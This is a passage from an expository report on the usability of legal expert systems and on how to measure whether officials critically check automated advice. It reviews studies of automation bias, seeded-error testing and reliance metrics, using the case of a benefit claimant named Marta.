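| May 2012 | 18 RenoStar staff | iTree with questions in lawyers' order; in an order meant for laypeople | 61%; 72% |
| December 2013 | 19 students | iTree, on two dismissals and a hit-and-run accident | 100%, 89% and 100% |
| April–May 2014 | 248 students | iTree, as one of five interfaces | 88% |

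In the first round, 81% of the participants preferred iTree to the version that asked one question at a time. They also felt more successful with it, giving the statement that they had solved the case correctly an average of 3.7 out of 6, against 2.5 for the other version. However, accuracy was almost the same, with nine people getting the right answer with iTree and eight with the other version.

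The comments suggested that the rule base was the main problem. Eleven of the 21 complained about wording, especially double negatives and legal jargon. The questions followed the order in which lawyers analyse a dismissal, so those meaningful to a layperson were several levels down. Four people thought the "-?-" button would bring up an explanation, but it recorded the answer "uncertain", so a user looking for help could easily enter an answer about the case by mistake.

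For the second round, the developers rewrote the questions and added a version arranged for laypeople. A somewhat larger share of users solved the case with it than with the lawyers' version, but they were less confident that they had. The table uses Freiberg's figures; *Clarification KBS as Consultation-Justification Mash Ups*, by Freiberg, Herrmann and Puppe, gives the two success rates the other way round. The developers then dropped the lay version because users had no clear preference and legal experts could write and maintain the lawyers' version more easily, since it followed a scheme they had all learned. That was sensible from the developers' side, but by Freiberg's figures the lay version led more people to the right answer.

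The two dismissal cases in the third round form a small natural experiment, because they used the same interface and rule base and differed only in their written stories. All 19 students solved the first case, but only 17 solved the second, and users trusted its result much less. Most gave no reasons for their answer to the second case. Freiberg suggests the difference arose because the second story didn't use the legal terms that appeared in the questions. Marta's official had the same difficulty translating "lives with a colleague" into the language of the statute. The missing reasons also show that a success rate doesn't distinguish users who understood the case from those who merely clicked through to the right answer.

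Early in 2014, 30 students of human-computer interaction inspected iTree, half of them by heuristic evaluation and half by cognitive walkthrough. Their reports led to several changes:

- The program coloured each answer by its effect on the conclusion, so "yes" was sometimes red and "no" green. Inspectors found this highly confusing, and the developers switched to yellow, white and blue.
- The panel with explanations changed whenever the pointer brushed against another question. The developers added a short delay.
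- Starting a new case erased the old one without warning, so they added a confirmation message.

The inspectors also found that a user could overrule an answer the program had derived from the details, leaving contradictory answers on the screen. They rated this 3.5 on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The program did not distinguish deliberate contradictions, which can be reasonable overrides, from accidental ones, which corrupt the result. After the later studies, Freiberg and colleagues listed a notice about such contradictions among the improvements they had partly made.

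The impressive rise from 43% to 88% can't be credited to the interface alone, because the rule base, the written cases and the participants also changed, and Freiberg and colleagues conclude that all of these affect the results. The rise still supports their case for repeated testing. The lawyers who wrote the questions could not have found most of these problems on their own, because they already knew what the terms meant.

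Whether 88% is good enough depends on who uses the system. Of the 248 students in the last round, 17 reached no conclusion and 12 reached a wrong one. Trained staff at a legal services company, whom Freiberg expects to be the main users, can ask colleagues, but a dismissed worker at home may have nobody to ask. Someone who gets no answer will probably look for help elsewhere, but someone wrongly told that the dismissal was lawful may do nothing. Under German law, a worker who doesn't go to court within three weeks generally loses the claim. A quality standard for legal software aimed at the public should therefore count wrong answers separately from unfinished consultations, which an overall usability score does not do.

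### An interface for eFLINT

Officials also need to know what they may do next in a case. eFLINT is a language for writing legal norms so that a program can track which actions they allow, forbid or require as a case develops. Its original interface was too technical for legal experts. *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT* (Verheijen, 2024) presents a new one designed for Dutch government organisations.

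The work began with interviews with seven people from four organisations. Almost all of them wanted links to the relevant legal sources while working on a case. One said that people didn't know enough about which norms applied, and that this led to mistakes and missed deadlines. Another was colour-blind, so the design marks urgent deadlines with differently filled clocks as well as colours. Each case has a page that lists the possible actions and labels them as allowed, not allowed or undetermined. An official can still carry out a forbidden action, but only after a warning and with a written reason. A colleague built a prototype from the design but, for lack of time, left out both the warning and the written reason.

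Six of the seven then tested the prototype on applications for an income allowance in the city of Utrecht, thinking aloud as they worked. Verheijen gave them four goals and almost no help.

The first task was to enter a new case from a written description, which said that the applicant lived in Utrecht. One user pointed out that living in a city is not the same as being registered there, and answered the question about registration with "unknown". The program then allowed no further action, so the user had to change the answer before the test could continue. This was unavoidable in a test of the interface, but it meant treating the answer a careful official should give as an obstacle.

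The second goal was to find out whether a violation had occurred in an existing case. Users clicked on a warning sign, but nothing happened, and they couldn't tell whether they had found what they were looking for. For the third goal, they had to record that the applicant no longer had a child living at home. All six did so, which made the task a complete success by the usual measure, but some failed to notice that the change had also altered which actions were legally allowed. Verheijen had predicted this in a cognitive walkthrough.

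Everyone also completed the fourth goal, to carry out the action with the nearest deadline. Most looked for it in the table of cases and tried to sort the table by date, which the prototype couldn't do. Nobody used the list of open actions that Verheijen had put on the home page for this purpose. The study had six users, at least four of whom already knew something about eFLINT, so it can show that such problems exist but not how common they would be in an office.

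### Liking a system and noticing its mistakes

None of these studies set out to test whether users would notice wrong advice, which requires planting mistakes in the advice and recording who follows it. But Freiberg's last round does allow a rough check on whether popular interfaces protect users from error. It included two pairs of interfaces, and the interfaces in each pair used the same rule base on the same subject, so they can be compared fairly. One pair covered choosing house plants and the other choosing a statistical method, so neither dealt with law. In the table, ratings run from 1 (very good) to 6 (very bad).

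| Subject and interface | Wrong result | Ease of use | Visual design | Belief that the result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, questions in separate boxes | 6% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Plants, compact newspaper-style columns | 10% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Statistics, one question at a time | 69% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Statistics, tree of choices | 61% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The interface that users found easier produced fewer wrong results with the plants but more with the statistics, so ease of use was no guide to accuracy. Freiberg suggests that, with the statistics, the simple sequence of single questions tempted people to answer too quickly, while in the tree they had to click for explanations and may have read them with more care. Users' belief in the result was no guide to accuracy either. In both pairs, it was slightly stronger for the interface that gave more of them wrong results,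 though the differences in belief are small and may be due to chance.

Users were partly aware of the problem, and rightly trusted the statistical results far less than the plant results. Most still ended with a wrong method, perhaps because they had no way to settle their doubts. An official who suspects that a refusal is wrong but doesn't know how the courts interpret "shares a household" is in much the same position.

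Usability matters for checking because nobody can act on a warning sign that explains nothing or a changed permission they never see. But it can't replace a test of accuracy. A developer who chose between the two statistics interfaces by their ratings for ease and design would have picked the one that gave 19 more people the wrong answer.

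## How to measure whether users check the advice

The rate at which officials accept a program's drafts doesn't show whether they check them. Suppose officials in the office that refused Marta accept 95% of the drafts. If 95% of the drafts are right, careful officials would accept about that many. Accepting a correct draft counts as agreement whether the official studied the file or simply pressed the key.

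*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show that the same agreement rate can produce very different numbers of correct decisions. A system makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and the user follows seven of them, an agreement rate of 70%. If the user rejects the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the user instead rejects three of the right ones, only four final decisions are right.

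Measuring how often users agree with advice, or how often they switch to it, doesn't show whether following the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Eight reported how often users agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often they switched to it.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, warned that the law may treat decisions as fully automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement alone is therefore not enough to put an office at fault, since it can still produce other evidence that its officials check the advice.

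### Designs that can detect checking

The most direct test uses seeded errors. Researchers take cases with known answers, put mistakes into some of the advice, and count how many of them the users notice. To test whether Marta's officials check facts, a researcher could prefill "shares a household: yes" in a file that contains a lodger's tenancy agreement. To test whether they check the rule, the researcher could lower the income limit in the rule base from €1,300 to €1,200 and include a claimant with €1,250 a month.

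Deciding how many errors to plant is difficult. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, but picked the reviews so that the advice was wrong in 8 cases out of 16. This yields plenty of data from each participant, but an official who found a wrong draft in every second file would probably soon grow suspicious. At a more realistic rate of one in twenty, the official would have to process 160 files to encounter eight errors.

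A study that uses seeded errors also needs a comparison group without the system to show that the advice caused a mistake, because people also make mistakes unaided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared people who prescribed medicines with correct computer support, with incorrect support and with none. Correct support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the system failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than the group without the system.

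Another option is to record each user's own answer before showing the advice. If an official first decides that Marta is entitled, then sees a draft refusal and signs it, the advice very likely changed the outcome. Schoeffer and colleagues caution that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision first, and that people may cling to their initial guess. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues add in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that asking for a first answer may itself reduce over-reliance, and can also lead people to reject good advice. Such a test may therefore make officials look more independent than they are in their daily work.

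Researchers who don't have users' answers from before they saw the advice can estimate them from a comparison group that never saw it. Suppose 40% of officials without the program reach a different conclusion from the program's, but only 10% of those who see its advice do. The advice reduced disagreement by 30 of the 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method and sets the rate to zero for any case in which the whole comparison group already agreed with the system. That choice seems questionable because it lowers the average for cases in which nobody had a reason to change their answer.

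### Error rates and signs of process

With the right answers in hand, a tester can calculate four rates.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Commission error rate | Wrong recommendations the user followed, divided by all wrong recommendations |
| Omission error rate | Problems the user missed after the system failed to raise them, divided by all problems it failed to raise |
| Correct override rate | Wrong recommendations the user overrode, divided by all wrong recommendations |
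| Mistaken override rate | Right recommendations the user overrode, divided by all right recommendations |

A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when users catch no more of the wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

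Omission errors take more work to measure. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of legal AI in the New York courts, Williams (2026) observes that a reviewer can find what is missing from a draft only by redoing the work. A tester therefore has to list in advance every issue a file raises. For the Dutch sanction decisions Groothuis examined, the list would include each circumstance that article 14(2) told officials to weigh.

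Calculating the rates separately for awards and refusals also makes sense. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment process in which a manager considers the successful candidate's profile but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Staff in a benefit office could do the same, and an average over all their decisions would hide it.

Evidence of how users reached their decisions helps to explain the error rates. A log can record how long an official spent on a file and which documents the official opened. Twenty seconds on a thirty-page file rules out a careful reading, but twenty minutes does not prove one, since the official may have been interrupted. The record of opened documents is more informative. If an official accepted Marta's refusal without opening the tenancy agreement, that suggests the weak, negligent form of automation bias.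 If the official opened it and still accepted the refusal, possible causes include deference and ignorance of how the courts define a household. Researchers can also ask users afterwards what they remember of the case, as Dijkstra did in experiments on legal advice that also measured effort.

A working office can do some of this measurement. ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. This information is in effect a seeded error, and an office that planted it in live files would need to intercept the resulting letters before they reached anyone.

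### The definitions of Schemmer and colleagues

Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a set of measures from Schemmer and colleagues. The measures require a record of the user's answer before seeing the advice, and they count only cases in which that answer differs from the advice. For yes-or-no questions, this leaves four outcomes, because either the first answer or the advice is correct, and the user either keeps the first answer or switches.

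| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* is the number of correct AI reliance cases divided by the number of cases in which the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the number of correct self-reliance cases divided by the number of cases in which the user's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and Schemmer and colleagues call the pair the *appropriateness of reliance*.

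One definition of *appropriate reliance* is a yes-or-no test. A user passes if they are more accurate with the advice than they are without it, and more accurate than the system alone. The term ordinarily means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, but a user can pass this test while sometimes failing to do either.

In the hotel-review experiment, 100 participants received advice without explanations. They kept a correct first answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong, but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice only 30% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it, so as a group they failed the test.

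Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the user's first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the system or already thought the same. They also see an ethical difference between advice that leads a person to abandon the right answer and advice that confirms a mistake the person would have made anyway.

This exclusion is a serious problem for a legal knowledge-based system, because the advice rests on the user's own answers and the two are often wrong together. Marta's refusal matched the official's own view, so the measures would exclude her case even if the official then read the tenancy agreement and corrected the answer, which is the kind of checking an office needs. Testers of these systems should therefore also report the plain override rates, which depend only on a correct answer prepared in advance.

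### When checking improves accuracy

For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula connects the override rates to the quality of the final decisions. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *d* the share of wrong advice that the user catches, and *f* the share of right advice that the user mistakenly overrides. Then

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

When a question has only two possible answers, the share of final answers that are right equals the share of cases where the user keeps right advice plus the share where the user overrides wrong advice, because overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. Schoeffer and colleagues call these two parts correct adherence and correct overrides.

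The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume 1,000 cases and a system that is right in 900 of them.

| | Accept everything | d = 0.5, f = 0.1 | d = 0.5, f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice corrected | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Right advice overridden | 0 | 90 | 18 |
| Right decisions | 900 | 860 | 932 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.932 |

Officials who catch half of all errors sound like useful reviewers. But if they also override a tenth of the right advice, they do more harm than good, because there is nine times as much right advice to spoil. Checking improves accuracy only if (1 − a)d is greater than af, or equivalently if

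d/f > a/(1 − a)

Here the threshold is 9. The ratio d/f is 5 in the middle column and 25 in the last. A user who can't tell right advice from wrong overrides both equally often, so the ratio is 1. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that such a user will never, on average, beat a system that is right more than half the time. The threshold rises steeply as systems improve, reaching 99 for a system that is right 99% of the time.

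Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) reached a similar conclusion by a slightly different argument in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user, working alone, 60%. The user considers each piece of advice but can't tell good from bad, and accepts half of it. Considering the advice leaves less time to solve the problem, so after rejecting it the user succeeds only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is lower than that of either the aid or the user alone, so this user would do better to accept all the advice or ignore all of it.

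Accuracy rises to 0.66 if the user can partly tell right advice from wrong, accepting 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong. That is better than the unaided user but worse than the aid. Lehner and colleagues also consider a user who cannot judge the aid but can predict with 70% accuracy whether they would solve a problem correctly on their own. This user works alone on the problems they expect to get right, accepts the aid's answer on the rest, and reaches an accuracy of 0.742, which is better than the aid. Lehner and colleagues assume that the prediction takes no time, which is optimistic.

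Their model fits many legal tasks better than the formula does, because rejecting a draft often means starting again under time pressure. Under this model, training might also help users decide what to check. For example, an official who knows that the program handles income limits well but depends on the user's own judgement about households can check only the household questions.

### Over-reliance as neglect of base rates

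A system's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to a particular answer. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that many users who over-rely on advice make a well-known mistake called base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is before looking at the evidence. The correct calculation uses Bayes' rule. If H is the conclusion and E is the system's advice that H is true, then

p(H given E) = recall × p(H) / [recall × p(H) + false positive rate × (1 − p(H))]

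Recall is the share of true cases that the system identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags.

A program might flag claimants who share a household. If 100 of 1,000 claimants share one, and the program flags 90 of them and 90 of the other 900, it is right about 900 claimants, but only half of its 180 flags are correct. An official who sees a flag and thinks "the program is 90% accurate, so this claimant probably shares a household" has ignored how few claimants share one.

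This also changes where checking is most useful. Among the flagged claimants, *a* is 0.5 and the threshold for d/f is 1, so even a modest ability to spot errors helps. Among the other 820, the program is right for 810 and the threshold is 81. An office with little time should therefore check the flagged claimants first.

The account is still only a proposal as a general explanation of over-reliance. In a related study, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI system. They found that the bias from training the system on too many dengue cases and the participants' own neglect of base rates reinforced each other, but this doesn't show that one problem consists of the other. Marta's official misread a legal term and was not weighing probabilities.

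### Why accuracy is not enough in law

If accuracy were all that mattered, the office with d = 0.5 and f = 0.1 should tell its officials to stop checking, because it would then make 100 wrong decisions per thousand instead of 140. This is a serious argument, since the people affected by those 40 extra mistakes gain little from knowing that a human looked at their files.

A public authority owes each applicant a decision based on that applicant's own facts, with reasons. An official who signs a draft without reading it can offer only the program's reasons. In British data protection law, the ICO's draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) counts a significant decision without meaningful human involvement as solely automated, which triggers extra safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following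 DUAA reforms* that human involvement must be assessed for every decision about a person, and that spot checks are not enough. A high average rate of checking therefore does not meet this standard.

Averages also don't show who bears the errors. A rule base that mishandles lodgers will refuse every lodger in Marta's position, whereas officials' mistaken overrides are probably more scattered. Some legal questions also have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. Williams notes that what counts as correct can depend on the jurisdiction and existing doctrine. Mikhaylova and colleagues recommend judging the reasoning in such cases. For Marta, a reviewer could check whether the official considered the tenancy agreement and gave reasons that fit it.

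If officials often override the system by mistake, the sensible response is to find out why. Telling them to sign everything would improve the figures in this example, but then no one would be in a position to notice that Marta is a lodger.

### Who takes part in the test

Most experiments on reliance recruit people who have no stake in the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs). These participants are cheap and easy to find, but they may have good reason to accept any advice they are shown and move on.

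*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines why studies disagree about automation bias. Of the studies it collected, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave crowd workers unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited people with relevant training but gave them tasks outside their normal work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when domain experts did realistic tasks, as they did in all four studies that found none.

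This pattern is a good reason not to apply a figure from crowd workers to judges or benefit officials. It is weaker evidence that expertise protects people, because the studies also used different systems and tasks of different difficulty, and the comparison was not randomised. Motivation could explain the pattern as well as knowledge does. Being good at a task may not make people good at using advice either. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams with AI helpers and found that a strong team rejected too much good advice, a weak team accepted too much bad advice, and middling teams struck the best balance.

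A benefit office would learn most by testing its own officials on familiar kinds of claim at their usual pace. A specialist with one file and a free afternoon might well find Marta's tenancy agreement, but that would be weak evidence that an official with thirty more claims to finish by Friday would find it too.

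## Laboratory experiments in which the system gives wrong legal advice

In the 1990s Jaap Dijkstra, a researcher at the University of Groningen, began to study how people respond to wrong advice from an expert system. Two of Dijkstra's paper titles reflect the worry behind this work. One from 1995 ends with "how to fool a lawyer", and one from 2001 ends with "the blind leading the sheep?" Dijkstra's doctoral thesis, *On the use of the computerised decision aids* (Dijkstra, 1998), describes the expert system as a "persuasive communicator". On this view, advice on a screen affects readers much as a speech or an advertisement does, and it may convince them for reasons unrelated to its quality.

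### The Elaboration Likelihood Model

Dijkstra took the explanation from the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who elaborate follow the "central route", in which they examine the arguments and compare them with what they already know. People who don't elaborate follow the "peripheral route" and judge the message by cues such as its source, its length, or how confident it sounds. The route a person follows depends on whether they want to think about the message and are able to.

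Suppose a second official has to countersign the refusal of Marta's allowance. On the central route, the official reads that Marta shares a household, wonders what that is based on, and opens the tenancy agreement. On the peripheral route, the official notes that the letter came from the program, that lawyers wrote the program's rules, and that yesterday's letters were fine. The official will be less willing to think about the refusal if thirty other claims are waiting, and less able to if they don't know how the courts interpret "shares a household".

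Psychologists have explained automation bias both as a way to save effort and as too much trust in the machine. The model connects the two, because trust in the source lets a person skip the effort. Researchers can test its predictions that people who accept advice on the peripheral route will report less effort and remember less of what they read, and that a change in the apparent source will affect them even if the arguments stay the same.

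Under the model, people who think hard can still miss the mistake. Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument as one that prompts mostly favourable thoughts in people who have been told to think about it. A legal argument can be strong in this sense and still be wrong. For example, "They live at the same address and share a kitchen, so they share a household" might well satisfy an attentive reader who doesn't know the case law.

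### The same argument from a person and from a program

In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) asked 84 participants to judge advice attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. The arguments were the same, but participants considered the expert system more objective and rational.

The form of the advice also affected how participants judged the problems. Some advice appeared as production rules, the "if these conditions hold, then this follows" format in which many expert systems store their knowledge. Participants thought a problem was easier when they both saw production rules and believed that an expert system had produced them. Designers often display rules so that users can check them, but users have little reason to check when a problem seems easy. Separate experiments have tested whether explanations help users find errors.

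A rule-based system gives the same result for the same answers, so users have some reason to consider it objective. But they are wrong to infer from this that its advice is correct.

It is less certain that these beliefs affect behaviour. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude only that such beliefs can influence how people use expert systems. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe the result more strongly. They report that the tasks were logic problems and that people agreed more with an argument when it came from an expert system. If the tasks were logic problems, the experiment is evidence about advice from computers in general, not about legal advice in particular.

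Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) measured behaviour directly in *Whom Do We Trust?*. They asked 48 people 20 multiple-choice questions about survival in the wilderness, such as how to tell which plants are safe to eat. Half the participants chatted with "Hugo", a researcher with a smiling profile picture, and half with "COCCO", a chatbot. A human experimenter sent all the messages in both conditions, using the same script. On half of the questions, the assistant contradicted whatever the participant had answered, sometimes with a hint.

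Participants followed the chatbot in 64% of cases and the human in 31%. They also discussed the questions far less with the chatbot. The chatbot group sent 4 messages that gave a reason for an answer, compared with 75 in the other group, and 15 that expressed doubt, compared with 61. The chatbot group's messages were also less than half as long on average. The Elaboration Likelihood Model would predict this, but people may type less to a machine simply because they see no point in explaining themselves to it.

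The comparison has two problems. The chatbot, COCCO, replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about twelve, so its speed may have made it seem more confident. The assistant also contradicted both right and wrong answers, so the 64% measures how often participants complied, not how often they were right to do so.

A label seems to matter most when people have little evidence of their own. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) describes an experiment in which 41 students looked for a hidden military target in simulated radar images. Each image disappeared after one second, and a detection program then displayed its result with a confidence rating. The program performed identically for all the students, but half had read that it was highly advanced, with superior test scores, and the other half that it was obsolete, with inferior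 scores.

The description made a significant difference only when the images were poor. The table shows the average number of times out of 24 that students reported a target in a poor image.

| Program's stated confidence | Images with a target | Reported, "advanced" program | Reported, "obsolete" program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 12 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| 25% | 6 | 9.0 | 10.1 |

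The difference in the last row may be due to chance. In the other two rows, students who believed in the program reported more targets than there were, while those who thought it obsolete reported close to the true number. Spain and Bliss had expected the "expert" label to encourage compliance, partly because of Dijkstra's work. Their students had been given a reason to trust one program more, so their mistake in following it was not irrational.

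The poor-image condition is the more interesting one for legal work. An official who can see from a birth certificate that a child is two years old has the equivalent of a clear image, but one who has never read a judgment about shared households has a very blurred one and will probably give more weight to the program's reputation.

### The 1999 experiment with wrong advice

None of these experiments combined a legal question with advice that was certain to be wrong. Dijkstra (1999) combined the two in an experiment with 71 participants, reported in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*. Amiot and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which participants also saw a correct analysis by an attorney. That analysis matters because Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available.

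In Dijkstra's experiment, 36 participants agreed with the expert system every time, although it was wrong, and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, scored lower on recall questions, and rated the cases as easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system, as the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts.

The recall scores are the most valuable part of this evidence because it is hard to fake remembering an argument, whereas people may misjudge their own effort or call a case easy to avoid looking slow. The difficulty ratings are worrying because the participants who made the most mistakes found the cases easiest. Asking staff which files gave them trouble would therefore direct a supervisor away from the files that most need checking.

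Splitting the group at one disagreement is crude, however, because it puts a participant who objected once together with one who rejected everything. It also gives little indication of how common uncritical users are outside the laboratory. Thirty-six out of 71 is 51%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 62%, even if the participants were a random sample of some larger group.

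### The 79% agreement rate

Later papers often reduce this research to one number. For example, Amiot and colleagues write that people agreed with an expert system's wrong advice on law cases 79% of the time. Dijkstra's own summary of the 1999 experiment reports a split of 36 and 35 participants but no overall rate, so the 79% figure is second-hand.

It is at least compatible with the split. Assume that the figure refers to all 71 participants and that everyone saw the same number of cases. The 36 who always agreed have a rate of 100%. For the overall rate to be 79%, the other 35 must have agreed with

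(0.79 × 71 − 36) / 35 = 0.57

or 57% of the wrong advice. So even the people who sometimes objected would have accepted more than half of it. This shows that the number is possible, not that it is right.

The 79% figure would be a share of decisions, not of people. It doesn't mean that the program misled users 79% of the time, because some participants would have reached the wrong conclusion without any advice. If 40% of unaided answers had been wrong in the same way, a comparison with people who never saw the advice would put the acceptance rate at 65%. If the cases had been harder and 70% of unaided answers had been wrong, the rate would be 30%.

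### Whether low effort causes agreement

Dijkstra's explanation is that people who didn't make an effort failed to notice the mistakes. The 1999 comparison can't establish this because its two groups were formed from participants' answers, not by assigning people to make more or less effort.

Disagreement could also have caused some of the extra effort and recall among the 35. A person can agree with advice by pressing a key but has to find a reason to disagree, which in this experiment may have meant working out why the attorney and the expert system differed. People who object to an argument therefore have to work harder and will probably remember it better.

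About half the participants could have accepted the advice every time even if none was by nature more trusting than the others. If each participant saw three cases (a number invented for illustration) and had the same 79% chance of accepting the advice in each, the share accepting all three would be 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 49%. That is 35 of the 71 participants, almost exactly the split Dijkstra found. Any difference in effort between the groups would then have to come from what happened during the task, such as a participant noticing something odd in one case and looking into it.

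Or a third factor may explain both. A participant who knew some law would be more likely to spot an error and also to remember the reasoning, since people more easily remember what they understand. A bored participant would agree with the system and forget the reasoning.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants to write down the reasons for the advice before they decide. If low effort causes agreement, this group should accept wrong advice less often. The annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite in their safety report is similar, but it varied the effort needed to correct a mistake, not to notice one.

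Whatever the direction of causation, an official who can't recall the reasons for a decision probably didn't study them, and an office can test for that.

### Whether expertise protects

Knowledge of the field should help, since the ability to judge a message is one of the two things that lead people to take the central route. The clearest test is a medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

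| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They were specialists doing a familiar task with the evidence in front of them. The review warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the product was simulated. Users would also stop trusting a real product fairly soon if it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

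Experts may resist advice without being better at judging it. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision game with an assistant that made mistakes. Those who said they knew this kind of task well reported more trust in the assistant but followed it less. An office that surveyed its staff about trust could therefore misjudge how much they follow the system's advice.

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* summarises three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants saw numerical predictions about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were not more likely to follow the algorithm in any of the studies, and in the third, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to. These results may differ from those of the experiments with Hugo and COCCO because Hugo was not presented as an expert on survival.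 People may favour a program over an ordinary person but not over a specialist. The results also don't show that the civil servants checked the predictions, because people can rely too much on both algorithms and experts.

More thought may not be enough to keep even professionals from following wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on physicians who answered clinical questions with CORA, a system that supplies citations with its answers. When physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 64.6% of cases. They gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a citation supported the wrong one, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

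These numbers are small, and physicians who had already changed their minds may have judged the citations more favourably. Still, the result is a problem for any remedy that relies on telling people to study the advice, because someone who judges whether a citation supports an answer has presumably paid some attention to the content. A lawyer who looks up the section named in a rule trace may likewise feel reassured to find that it concerns shared households, although the error lies in how the official applied it to Marta.

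### From the experiment to the office

Dijkstra's participants had less at stake than an official, who answers to a supervisor and whose mistakes can leave a claimant without rent money. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, responsibility should make people think harder. But officials also handle the same kind of claim every day under time pressure, and routine makes people think less. It isn't obvious which influence is stronger, so officials in a given office could follow wrong advice more or less often than the participants did.

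Familiarity with the system makes the comparison even harder. Participants have never used the program before and have no record to judge it by, whereas an official may have used it for years and know where it goes wrong. But if the program is nearly always right, the official will mostly have learned to trust it, just as the first ten mammograms were meant to build the radiologists' trust.

What users learn also depends on whether they find out about errors. Logg and colleagues cite Dijkstra's work as evidence that people still prefer a program's output after seeing it err, but they also review experiments in which people turned to human judgement after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. However, a participant who accepts wrong advice and never learns that it was wrong has not seen the program err. The same is true of the official in Marta's case, unless Marta appeals.

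Accepting all the system's advice may have been sensible for some participants. Lehner and colleagues showed that a user who can't tell when an aid is likely to be wrong does better to accept all its advice than to pick and choose, provided the aid is more accurate than the user. A participant with no legal training could reasonably have assumed that a legal expert system met this condition, though the experimenter had made sure it didn't. In an office where the program is right 95% of the time, accepting all its advice would produce few errors, but they would fall on people whose cases the program handles badly.

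Practising lawyers can choose not to use the system, an option that experiments usually remove. Timmer and Rietveld interviewed professionals who said that lawyers often kept drafting contracts in a word processor when the contract software saved them no time. So the lawyers who do use a system may be those who most value its speed, and perhaps those least inclined to slow down and check its output. Benefit officials can seldom opt out, because the program also produces the letter and records the decision.

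## Benefit officials working with rule-based systems

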